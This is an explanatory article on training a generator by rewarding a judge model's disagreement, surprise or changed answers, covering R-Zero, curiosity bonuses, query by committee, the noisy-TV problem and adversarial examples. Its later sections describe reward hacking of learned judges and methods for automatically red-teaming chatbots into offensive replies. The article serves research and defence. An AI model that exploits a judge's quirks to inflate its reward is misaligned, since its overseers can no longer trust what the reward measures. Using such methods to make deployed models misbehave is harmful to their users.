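# Rewarding one model for another model's disagreement, surprise or changed answers

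## How one model can be rewarded for another model's uncertainty

In machine learning, several methods train one model by scoring its output according to how a second model reacts to it. The first model, the generator, might produce an exam question, a robot's movement, an argument, an image or a scientific hypothesis. The second, the judge, predicts, answers or gives a verdict. The generator's reward rises when the judge predicts wrongly, when several judges contradict one another, when one judge answers the same question differently on repeated tries, or when its verdict changes. All of these reactions can be called instability.

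This kind of reward is appealing largely because it avoids the cost of human markers. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models in mathematics without any human-written questions or answers. They started with two copies of one model. One copy, the Challenger, wrote questions, and the other, the Solver, attempted each question ten times. The Challenger earned the highest reward for questions on which the Solver's answers split.

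Such a system needs a generator, a judge, a formula that turns the judge's reaction into a number, and an optimiser that changes the generator's behaviour to raise that number. The optimiser is usually reinforcement learning. At each step an agent receives an observation and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. It then receives the next observation and a reward. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for such agents, distinguishes extrinsic rewards, which come from the environment (points in a game, say), from intrinsic rewards, which the learning system computes itself. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

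When the generator is a language model, the model is the policy, and a whole written question can count as one action. Huang and colleagues' Challenger writes a group of questions, and each question gets a score. Training then makes the questions that scored above the group's average more probable, regardless of why they scored well.

A system can also optimise the reward without changing the generator's weights. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) runs a tree search over scientific hypotheses and gives more of the budget to branches that have already produced high rewards.

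Systems also differ in whether the judge is frozen, keeping the same weights while the generator trains, or co-trained, changing along with it. Huang and colleagues alternate. The Solver stays frozen while the Challenger trains, then the Challenger stays frozen while the Solver trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers matched its most common one. The Challenger therefore faces a fixed judge within each of its training phases, but the judge changes from one phase to the next. In the robotics and video-game work of *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019), the judges retrain continually on whatever the agent has just experienced. A weakness in a frozen judge keeps yielding reward throughout training, whereas co-training may remove the weakness or introduce another.

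### Four measures of instability

The oldest of the four measures is prediction error. A judge f sees a situation x and an action a and predicts what will follow, and the reward is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual outcome x′:

r = ‖f(x, a) − x′‖²

If the judge predicts that a ball will stop at position 3 and it stops at position 5, the reward is the squared error, 4. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used this kind of reward as a curiosity bonus for agents. It measured the error in learned features of the scene instead of raw pixels, and trained those features to keep only the information that helps predict the agent's actions.

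Variance across an ensemble replaces the single judge with k judges, and compares them with one another instead of with the outcome:

r = (1/k) Σ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here f̄ is the average prediction. If two judges predict positions 3 and 5, the average is 4 and the variance is 1. Pathak and colleagues used five judges, each with its own random starting weights and random resample of the data, so that their predictions would differ wherever the data did not constrain them. The formula does not include the outcome x′, so a system can compute the reward before the agent acts, and where the policy allows it, the optimiser can follow the formula's gradient directly instead of learning by trial and error.

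Prediction error and disagreement between judges can differ greatly, as tosses of a fair coin show. If heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, a judge that has seen many tosses predicts 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. Five such judges all predict 0.5, so the variance of their predictions is zero.

Inconsistency among one model's sampled answers suits language models, which can give a different answer each time they run. Huang and colleagues draw m answers to a question, take the most common one as a stand-in for the truth, and call the share of answers that match it p̂. The reward is

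r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when five of the Solver's ten answers match, and drops to 0.4 when eight match and 0 when all ten match. It also falls when the answers scatter: ten different answers give a p̂ of 0.1 and a reward of only 0.2. Huang and colleagues think very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed, and they filter such questions out of the Solver's training data. They call p̂ the Solver's "empirical accuracy", but it measures agreement with the Solver's own majority answer, so the reward is zero whether the Solver gives the same right answer ten times or the same wrong one.

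This score is still in use. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on the same framework for questions about images, but objects that the score measures only how uncertain the solver is, not whether solving the problem would help it learn to use tools. The score also needs a rule for when two answers are the same. In mathematics, a program can check whether two expressions are equivalent. For free text, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe a method that groups two answers together if each logically entails the other, then measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups.

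In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) reward a question-writer for two different quantities, inconsistency within one model and disagreement between models. They use three frozen solvers, two of which share the same weights but sample with different degrees of randomness. If each solver answers a question ten times, and the first two always answer "A" while the third always answers "B", each solver is perfectly consistent. But twenty of the thirty pooled answers are "A", so p̂ is 0.67 and the inconsistency score is 0.33, on a version of the formula that runs from 0 to 0.5. The disagreement score is 0.58, on a scale from 0 when all three solvers' most common answers match to 1 when all three differ.

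The remaining measure compares two readings of the same judge, one before and one after it sees something new. In its simplest form the reward is 1 if the answer flips and 0 if it stays. Agarwal and colleagues use a more graded version. They ask a language model n times whether a hypothesis is true, run an experiment on a dataset to test it, and ask n more times with the results in the prompt. If the model answers "true" k₁ times before and k₂ times after, its two beliefs are Beta distributions, which are curves over all the probabilities between 0 and 1:

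before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The size of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second curve from the first, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The shift counts only if the average belief crosses 0.5, in which case the tree search receives a reward of 1.

Suppose the model is asked ten questions before the experiment and ten after it, and its "true" answers rise from two to ten. The average belief goes from 0.25 to 0.59, the divergence is about 3.2, and the hypothesis counts as surprising. If the "true" answers rise only to seven, the divergence is still 1.3 and most of the new answers favour the hypothesis. But the formula pools the old answers with the new, so the average reaches only 0.45 and the reward is zero. Whether a flip has occurred therefore depends partly on how the formula combines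 the answers, as well as on the judge.

### Uncertainty that more data would remove

Researchers call uncertainty "epistemic" if more data or training can reduce it, and "aleatoric" if they can't. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from too little data to be sure of the figure. More records would make the 20% estimate more reliable but wouldn't change the 50%.

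The standard way to separate the two uses entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes",

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Take M judges with probabilities p₁ to p_M and average p̄. Then

H(p̄) = I + (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The last term, the expected entropy, is the average of the judges' individual uncertainties and represents the irreducible part of the total. The remaining term, I, represents the reducible part. It is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of judge, or how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which judge to believe.

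| Judge A | Judge B | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is 0.5 in the first three rows, so total entropy is the same for all three. When both judges give 0.5, they predict as they would for a coin toss. If one gives 0 and the other 1, a single observation shows which was wrong.

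In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used this difference to choose which examples a person should label next. They looked for inputs on which the model's overall prediction is uncertain but each hypothesis within it gives a confident prediction. A generator with mutual information as its reward would produce such inputs itself.

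Mutual information also detects some disagreements that the variance of the judges' average predictions misses, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out. If one judge expects a value near 0 and another expects either −1 or +1 with equal probability, the variance is zero because their averages are the same, even though the two forecasts barely overlap.

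The formula does not reliably separate "reducible" from "irreducible" uncertainty. Two judges that have never seen a relevant example may both give 0.5, and the formula then counts their shared ignorance as irreducible. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that holds every probability between 0 and 1 to be equally likely, a common way to represent knowing nothing. This learner's mutual information is only 0.28 bits, and its expected entropy is 0.72 bits. The learner in the table's second row has the maximum mutual information, 1 bit, although it has already narrowed the matter to two possibilities. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. They also trained image classifiers on growing shares of a dataset, and in three of four cases the supposedly irreducible part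 started high and fell as data was added, which a truly irreducible quantity would not do.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and show that the estimate can be far off when there is little data. They add that it can still be a good guide to which example to label next, and in their comparison it did so better than total entropy. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the kind of model and its inputs. For example, a coin toss is pure chance for a model given only the coin, but less so for one also given the coin's speed and spin.

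Practical shortcuts can make the split even less clear. Selvendran and Zhang reduce each solver to its most common answer before they measure disagreement, which treats every solver as certain. Three solvers that guess at random may well have three different most common answers. The question then gets the maximum disagreement score, even though the mutual information between the answer and the choice of solver is close to zero.

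### Quirks, real structure and reward hacking

All of these measures describe the judge. Learning whether the judge's reaction corresponds to anything outside it requires a gold check, which is a trusted test of correctness, such as a known answer or an expert's review, that plays no part in the generator's reward. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, so they call for this kind of external grounding. They also warn that the reference, whether a program, an expert or a sensor, may have faults.

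A quirk of the judge and real structure in the task or the world can produce the same reward. A quirk is a reaction of the judge that the gold check does not support, such as switching from a correct answer to a wrong one because somebody added an irrelevant sentence. Real structure is a property of the task or the world that the gold check confirms. For example, solvers may split over a well-posed problem, and a worked solution may show that it contains a step they often get wrong.

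Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving, or while harming, what its designers wanted it to measure. Formal definitions are narrower. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first, which applies the term where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is extremely strict. Over the set of all policies that choose actions by probability, two reward functions meet it only if one of them is constant. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, but this result does not establish how often training leads to hacking.

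*Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a baseline policy. A Challenger whose reward climbs while its Solver learns nothing would not meet this definition, but it is reward hacking in the broader sense.

Whether exploiting a model's quirk counts as a failure depends on what the generator is for. A question that exploits an oddity in how a solver reads punctuation is probably a waste of effort if the generator is meant to teach the solver mathematics, but the same kind of question is exactly what is needed if the generator is meant to find a judge's faults before somebody else does.

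Researchers disagree about what such rewards lead a model to find. Many who work on exploration and self-generated training questions think a judge's uncertainty shows what is left to learn, so a generator rewarded for it will collect useful experience. Red-teamers, who attack a model to expose its weaknesses, consider its failures worth finding for their own sake. Sceptics reply that optimising hard against any learned judge mostly finds the judge's errors, because exploiting them is often the easiest way to earn reward. Advocates of debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, believe that an opponent with a reason to expose false arguments keeps the judge accurate.

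## The case that uncertainty shows what is left to learn

If two judges make different definite predictions about the same event, at least one of them is wrong, and observing the event will expose the mistake. An event on which the judges agree is less likely to teach them anything. This is the main reason for treating uncertainty as a guide to what is left to learn. The argument comes from active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples to ask about, and there is proof that it works for some simple problems.

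### Query by committee

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) studies a learner that has to work out a hidden rule from yes-or-no answers. The method picks a committee of rules at random from the version space, which is the set of all rules that fit the answers so far. It then looks for an input that half the committee labels "yes" and half labels "no", and asks for the true label. Every rule that gave the wrong label drops out, and the next committee is drawn from the rules that remain.

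If a fraction F of the version space labels an input "yes", the learner gains H(F) bits on average from the answer, where H is the entropy function. An even split gives the maximum of 1 bit and halves the version space, while a 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits. For most learners the version space is too complex to measure directly, so the committee serves as a sample of it.

A simple example is the high-low game, in which the learner tries to find a secret number between 0 and 1. After each guess, it is told whether the secret is higher or lower. The version space is the interval where the secret could still be. Guessing the midpoint halves this interval, so after ten questions its length is 1/1,024. If the learner then picks a number at random from the interval as its estimate of the secret, it will misjudge whether a new number is above or below the secret about once in 3,000 tries. If the ten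 questions are chosen at random instead, the average error is about 1 in 18, because many of them fall outside the interval, where the learner could already work out the answer.

Seung and colleagues found the same contrast for the perceptron, a simple classifier that outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. The error eventually falls in proportion to one over the number of examples when they are random, but exponentially when a committee chooses them. At first, though, a two-member committee did little better than random choice. The search also slows as the committee members improve, because inputs they disagree on become rarer.

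These calculations used a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Freund, Seung and colleagues gave a proof for a committee of two in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997). Their algorithm takes unlabelled examples from a natural stream one at a time, draws two rules at random from the version space, and asks for a label only if the two disagree. To bring the error below ε, it must inspect roughly 1/ε examples. If each question yields at least g bits of information on average, the number of labels it needs grows only as (d/g) log(1/ε), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples but only about twice as many labels. For perceptrons, they proved that g stays above a fixed value if the inputs and the possible rules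 are spread fairly evenly. In a closely related problem, g is at least 0.672 bits, however many dimensions the input has.

The proof treats the true rule as one more random draw from the version space, so two random rules disagree on a new example exactly as often as one random rule gets it wrong. The learner can estimate its error rate from disagreement, without any labels, and can stop after a long run of examples without disagreement. This is the strongest support for the view that uncertainty shows what is left to learn.

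It makes the demanding assumptions that the labels contain no noise, that the true rule is among those the learner can represent, and that the committee is a fair sample of the rules still possible. Freund and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem, but pointed to experiments in which similar methods had worked on noisy data.

They also showed that high information gain does not by itself guarantee low error. Suppose a learner has two secret numbers to find, so its version space is a rectangle. A question about either number can halve the rectangle and so yield a full bit. But if the learner asks only about the first number, it gains a bit every time and learns nothing about the second, so its error stays high. Query by committee avoids this problem because it picks its questions from the natural stream, which includes questions about both numbers.

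Query by committee selects its queries from existing inputs, so it avoids a problem that two earlier researchers, Baum and Lang, had when their program constructed its own queries for a handwriting classifier. Many of the images were blends of characters that people could not recognise. A generator that writes questions or produces images also constructs its own inputs, so the guarantee for query by committee does not apply to it.

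### Curiosity bonuses

A game-playing agent or a robot arm can't pick examples from a stream, because it has to act to reach them. Its extrinsic reward may also be so rare that random movement almost never earns any. A curiosity bonus is an intrinsic reward for reaching situations that its judge does not yet predict well.

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller in proportion to its world model's prediction error. The world model, the judge here, trains on whatever the controller encounters. As its error in familiar situations shrinks, so does the reward, and the controller moves to situations the world model still predicts poorly.

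The scheme has a flaw in worlds that are partly random, where some errors never go away. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore rewarded learning progress, meaning the fall in error. A second network, C, learns to estimate how large the judge's error will be in each situation x. After each observation the networks update, and the reward is

r = C_before(x) − C_after(x)

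If the estimated error drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the reward is 0.2, and if the estimate rises, the reward is negative. In an artificial world of 100 states, where some responses were random and others predictable, the judge's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search. That experiment did not include the older error reward, so it can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress rather than error.

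*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* returned to prediction error in 2017, on the grounds that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Its Intrinsic Curiosity Module changes what the judge has to predict. Leaves moving in a breeze would keep a judge of raw pixels wrong forever, although they make no difference to the agent. The module has an encoder φ that turns each image into a short list of features. One network learns to work out from the features of two successive images which action the agent took, which pushes the encoder to keep what the agent can influence and drop the rest. Another predicts the features of the next image x′, and its error sets the reward:

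r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(x′) − φ(x′)‖²

Here φ̂(x′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* tested the module in a maze from the video game *Doom* whose only extrinsic reward lay 270 steps from the start. The agent with the module scored 100%, and the same learning algorithm without it scored 0%. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that received no reward from the game got through more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying cut it off from new scenes. A pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross stopped it from going further.

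Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the judge a stranger task. A neural network f with random weights, which never trains, converts each image into a list of numbers. The judge f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the images that the agent has met, and the reward is its error on the newest image:

r = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful because the judge copies f well on images like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. The bonus worked best in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm with no bonus. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms but rarely completed the level, which requires a player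 to save keys instead of using them on the nearest doors.

The size of this bonus is hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the bonus is a distance between network outputs, with no fixed scale, and that how fast it shrinks over repeated visits depends on the details of training. Two rooms the agent has visited equally often may therefore earn different bonuses.

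Pathak and colleagues used the variance of their judges' predictions to train a real robot arm, with no reward for touching anything, then tested it with unfamiliar objects. The arm touched an object in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for an arm trained on prediction error. The comparison with the prediction-error arm doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the disagreement-trained arm followed the gradient of its reward directly, while the other learned by trial and error, which usually needs far more data.

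### The noisy-TV problem

In a thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction errors comes across a television showing white noise. Each frame is random, so the error stays high, and the agent earns more by watching than by exploring. A coin that the agent could toss repeatedly would have the same effect.

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a judge's error may be high: it was trained on too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the judge lacks the information or the capacity to represent the answer, or training failed to find the best available fit. Only a shortage of examples makes the error a good guide to where the agent should go next. An agent can also get stuck on outcomes that aren't random. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but predicting where each one will end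 up is so hard that the robot might never turn to another object.

Burda and colleagues saw an agent fall into this trap in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that contains no television. They changed only the judge's task, having it predict features of the next image from the current image and action. The average score fell from 8,152 to 400, well below what the learning algorithm achieved with no bonus. By the end of training the agent was moving back and forth between two rooms. The game's controls sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so when the agent stood near a doorway the judge could not predict which room would appear next. This small amount of randomness caused a large error that training could not remove. Similar behaviour appeared in two other games, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

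The Intrinsic Curiosity Module protects against some of this. In one test, white noise filled 40% of the agent's view of the *Doom* maze. The agent with the module still learned to reach the goal, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. But the noise there had nothing to do with the agent's actions. If the agent holds a remote control that brings up a random picture, the change of picture shows that it pressed the button. Training then leads the encoder to keep information about the picture, so the unpredictable content affects the reward again. Pathak and colleagues also criticize these features for failing when the agent itself is the source of the noise.

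Random Network Distillation handles this problem differently, by removing chance from what the judge has to predict. The judge is given an image and predicts the random network's output, which is always the same for the same image. A screen that only ever shows heads or tails therefore soon becomes familiar, and the bonus fades. If the screen has an endless supply of new pictures, the bonus lasts until the judge copies the random network well on pictures of that kind.

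Even this agent, once it had collected the points it could reliably get, often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's experience because they are difficult to bring about. The bonus was probably rewarding unfamiliar situations, as intended, but it no longer helped the agent progress in the game.

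### Rewarding disagreement or progress

One way to address the noisy-TV problem is to reward disagreement between judges. As with the fair coin, judges trained on enough examples of a random event all predict its average outcome, so they stop disagreeing even though they still make errors.

The other reply is to reward the fall in error, as Schmidhuber had done in 1991. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) illustrates this with a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new pattern that the judge can learn, and every blue box contains white noise. The judge improves only when the agent opens red boxes, so the agent learns that red boxes tend to lead to progress and opens the next one before it has seen what is inside.

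To illustrate how the rewards differ, consider an agent that can either press a button on a screen, which then shows 1 or 0 with equal probability, or enter an unexplored room, where the light is always on and counts as 1. Before training, one judge predicts 0.2 for both the screen and the room, and another predicts 0.8 for both. Suppose one round of training is enough for both judges to learn the average outcomes, 0.5 for the screen and 1 for the room.

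| Reward | Screen, before training | Room, before training | Screen, after training | Room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Disagreement | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in error over the next round | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

Prediction error here is the two judges' average squared error. For the screen, each judge is off by 0.2 half the time and by 0.8 the other half, so the average is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. In the room, the judge that predicts 0.2 has a squared error of 0.64 and the other has 0.04, so the average is also 0.34. Disagreement is the variance of 0.2 and 0.8, which is 0.09.

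Before training, neither error nor disagreement distinguishes the screen from the room. After training, the error reward is still 0.25 for every press of the button and zero for the room, so the agent goes back to the screen. The disagreement reward is zero for both. The learning progress reward is almost four times as large for the room as for the screen during the first round, and zero after that.

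In practice, the judges' disagreement about the screen fades gradually. If each judge trains on its own random resample of the tosses, the variance of their averages will be about 0.01 after 25 tosses and about 0.0025 after 100. By contrast, a single visit may be enough for the judges to learn what is in the room. So disagreement can keep an agent at a random event for some time, but not indefinitely.

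Pathak and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a randomly chosen digit from 2 to 9. Even after long training, prediction error gave a higher reward for the 1s, whereas disagreement fell almost to zero for both. They also used two versions of an existing maze, one with a television that the agent could switch to random pictures. Without the television, disagreement and prediction error worked about equally well. With it, the agent rewarded for disagreement did better at reaching the goal. These results support the claim that disagreement works better than prediction error when outcomes are random, but they don't establish that it identifies whatever is worth learning.

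### Where the replies fall short

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share. If both judges predict 0.9 for a room that turns out to be dark, their disagreement is zero, but each has a squared error of 0.81. An agent rewarded only for disagreement has no reason to enter the room and discover the mistake. Different starting weights and resampled data make the judges more varied, but resampling can't add data that was never collected. This is where practical ensembles differ most from the theory of query by committee, in which the judges are a fair sample of every rule that could still be true.

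A small ensemble can also miss a real split by chance. Suppose 80% of the possible judges would answer "yes" to a question and 20% would answer "no". Two judges drawn at random will agree 68% of the time, and five will all agree 33% of the time. In those cases, a reward based on their final answers is zero even though the possible judges are divided. Adding judges reduces this risk but takes more computation, and it doesn't help with a mistake that they all share.

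The source of the disagreement also matters. In video games with randomly repeated actions, Pathak and colleagues compared their ensemble with a single network that produced varied predictions by switching off some of its units at random. Disagreement among the single network's predictions was a worse guide to exploration, perhaps because switching off units gives poor estimates of uncertainty.

Learning progress is harder to measure than disagreement because it requires comparing the judge at two different times. Suppose a judge always predicts 0.6 for the coin-flip screen. Over ten tosses with four heads, its average squared error is 0.28, and over the next ten, with seven heads, it is 0.22. The measured error falls by 0.06, although the judge has learned nothing. Testing the old and new versions of the judge on the same tosses removes this false signal, and Schmidhuber's 2010 theory requires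 it. Testing both versions on an agent's whole history takes more computation as the history grows, so practical systems had used only part of it.

Progress can also take time to appear. If a judge needs a hundred examples of something before its error begins to fall, the agent gets no reward for the first ninety-nine, just as it would get none for white noise. The agent may then give up on something it could have learned with more practice. Rewarding disagreement may work better here, provided that the judges are wrong in different ways.

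The same difficulties arise when the generator is a language model learning to reason. If every attempt at a hard mathematics problem fails, a reward for correct answers doesn't show which attempt was closest, much as in a maze with a distant goal. A bonus for text to which the model gave a low probability would encourage more varied attempts. But an odd choice of words is also improbable, so it can act like the noisy television. A bonus for disagreement among several judges that predict whether an attempt will succeed would not reward odd wording that leaves their predictions unchanged. But it would also not reward a promising approach if all the judges wrongly predicted that it would fail.

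Laskin and colleagues tested whether what an agent learns out of curiosity helps it later. They compared eight methods, including the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, Random Network Distillation and ensemble disagreement, all with the same optimiser. Each agent practised for up to two million steps with only intrinsic reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of several tasks, such as making a simulated body walk or a robot arm reach a target. Among agents that learned from images, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did best, even though the other two curiosity methods are newer and more sophisticated. These tasks contain no noisy television, so they don't test the main advantage of disagreement.

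Longer exploration failed to improve later performance or made it worse in 9 of 18 comparisons, which grouped the eight methods into three families. When agents received exact positions and speeds instead of images, those that started from random weights with no prior exploration were competitive with most of the methods. An agent can reduce its judge's uncertainty about how a body moves without learning the movements that a later task will need.

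## The case for searching out a model's failures

People who test a chatbot before its release care more about finding every input that makes it misbehave than about what is left to learn, because users may come across the same inputs. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

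Red-teamers and researchers in adversarial robustness, the study of how models behave on inputs designed to fool them, favor searching out a model's failures. They think average performance is a poor guide to a model's safety because an attacker looks for the worst case. An attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can use it repeatedly against every copy of the model, even if that failure occurs only once in a million ordinary conversations.

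### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how to make them for image classifiers. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

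Here f is the classifier, and every pixel of the altered image must stay within the normal brightness range. The classifier is a frozen judge, and the search succeeds when its answer changes. The exact solution is hard to compute, so the paper uses a numerical optimiser that balances the size of the change against the classifier's error.

The search succeeded for every network and image tested, with changes that people could hardly see. Random changes were far less effective. For one small network that read handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training image. Random noise with a typical size of 0.1 caused no errors. Testing only with random noise would have made this network look robust.

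Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that the cause is simple addition. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. All these changes then push the score the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score shifts by

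εmn

With 1,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score shifts by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, raising the score from −2 to 3 increases the probability from 12% to 95%. With ten inputs, the same change per input would shift the score by 0.05. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all 1,000 weights have size 0.5 and each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is about 0.16.

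A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method makes the change

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the error of a network with weights θ on an image x whose true label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether to raise or lower each pixel to increase the error. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε in that direction, so it needs one gradient calculation per image instead of a long search. With ε = 0.25, one digit classifier got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits, because each pixel is essentially either ink or blank paper.

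The linear explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many regions, with the network following a different linear formula in each. This contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. The arithmetic remains exact for linear classifiers, and the attack works on neural networks whatever the reason. Some researchers think the attack exploits real patterns in the data, which would make the classifier's reaction less of a quirk.

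Robustness researchers look for such failures in order to repair them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, making new adversarial images as the network changed. Its error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% to 90%. In a related experiment, adversarial training also reduced the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But when the repaired network misclassified an adversarial image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

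### Red-teaming as reinforcement learning

Early attempts to fool language models often produced unintelligible strings that no ordinary user would type. Perez and colleagues wanted to find failures that users might encounter, so they had a language model, the red model, write natural questions. A target chatbot replies to each question, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. The chatbot and classifier together act as the judge, so the red model's reward depends on both the reply and the classifier's estimate.

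A red model with 280 billion parameters was first prompted to continue a list of questions, and it wrote half a million. The scorer classed 3.7% of the replies to them as offensive. The red model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose with the scorer's estimate of the probability that a reply was offensive. The share of offensive replies passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

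Plain reinforcement learning tends to make a red model repeat itself because the objective doesn't reward variety. Suppose the red model can ask two questions, one that makes the target model fail every time and one that does so 90% of the time. It earns the most reward by asking only the first. Even if both always work, asking only the first earns as much reward as alternating. And if the red model happens to ask one question more often, that question is rewarded more often and becomes more common still. A developer who fixes the weakness behind that question may leave many others undiscovered.

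Perez and colleagues limited the repetition by penalising the red model for moving too far from the model it started as. With a stronger penalty, the questions stayed more varied but fewer of them succeeded. At one setting, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those of paid human attackers, but the two groups found different kinds of failure. About 36% of the human attackers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the red models' questions, so Perez and colleagues recommended using both.

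Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, addressed the repetition by borrowing the idea of a curiosity bonus. If π is the red model, x is the prompt it writes and y is the target's reply, training maximises the average of

R(y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref) − λ_E log π(x) + Σ λᵢBᵢ(x)

- R(y) is the scorer's reward, such as the estimated probability that the reply is toxic.
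- D(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the red model and a reference model, which is an ordinary language model. Subtracting it keeps the prompts close to natural language.
- −λ_E log π(x) is the entropy bonus. It is larger for prompts to which the red model gives a low probability, and so discourages it from settling on a few.
- Each Bᵢ(x) is a novelty bonus, which falls as the prompt becomes more similar to earlier ones. One bonus counts short runs of words that the prompts share. The other compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

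The weights β, λ_E and λᵢ set how much each term counts. For example, the scorer might give a familiar prompt 0.9 and a new one 0.7. If their similarity penalties are 0.8 and 0.1, the totals are 0.1 and 0.6, so the new prompt is the better choice. It will lose this advantage after many repetitions, as its own similarity penalty grows. The entropy bonus depends only on the red model's current probabilities, whereas the novelty bonuses depend on a record of everything it has written during training.

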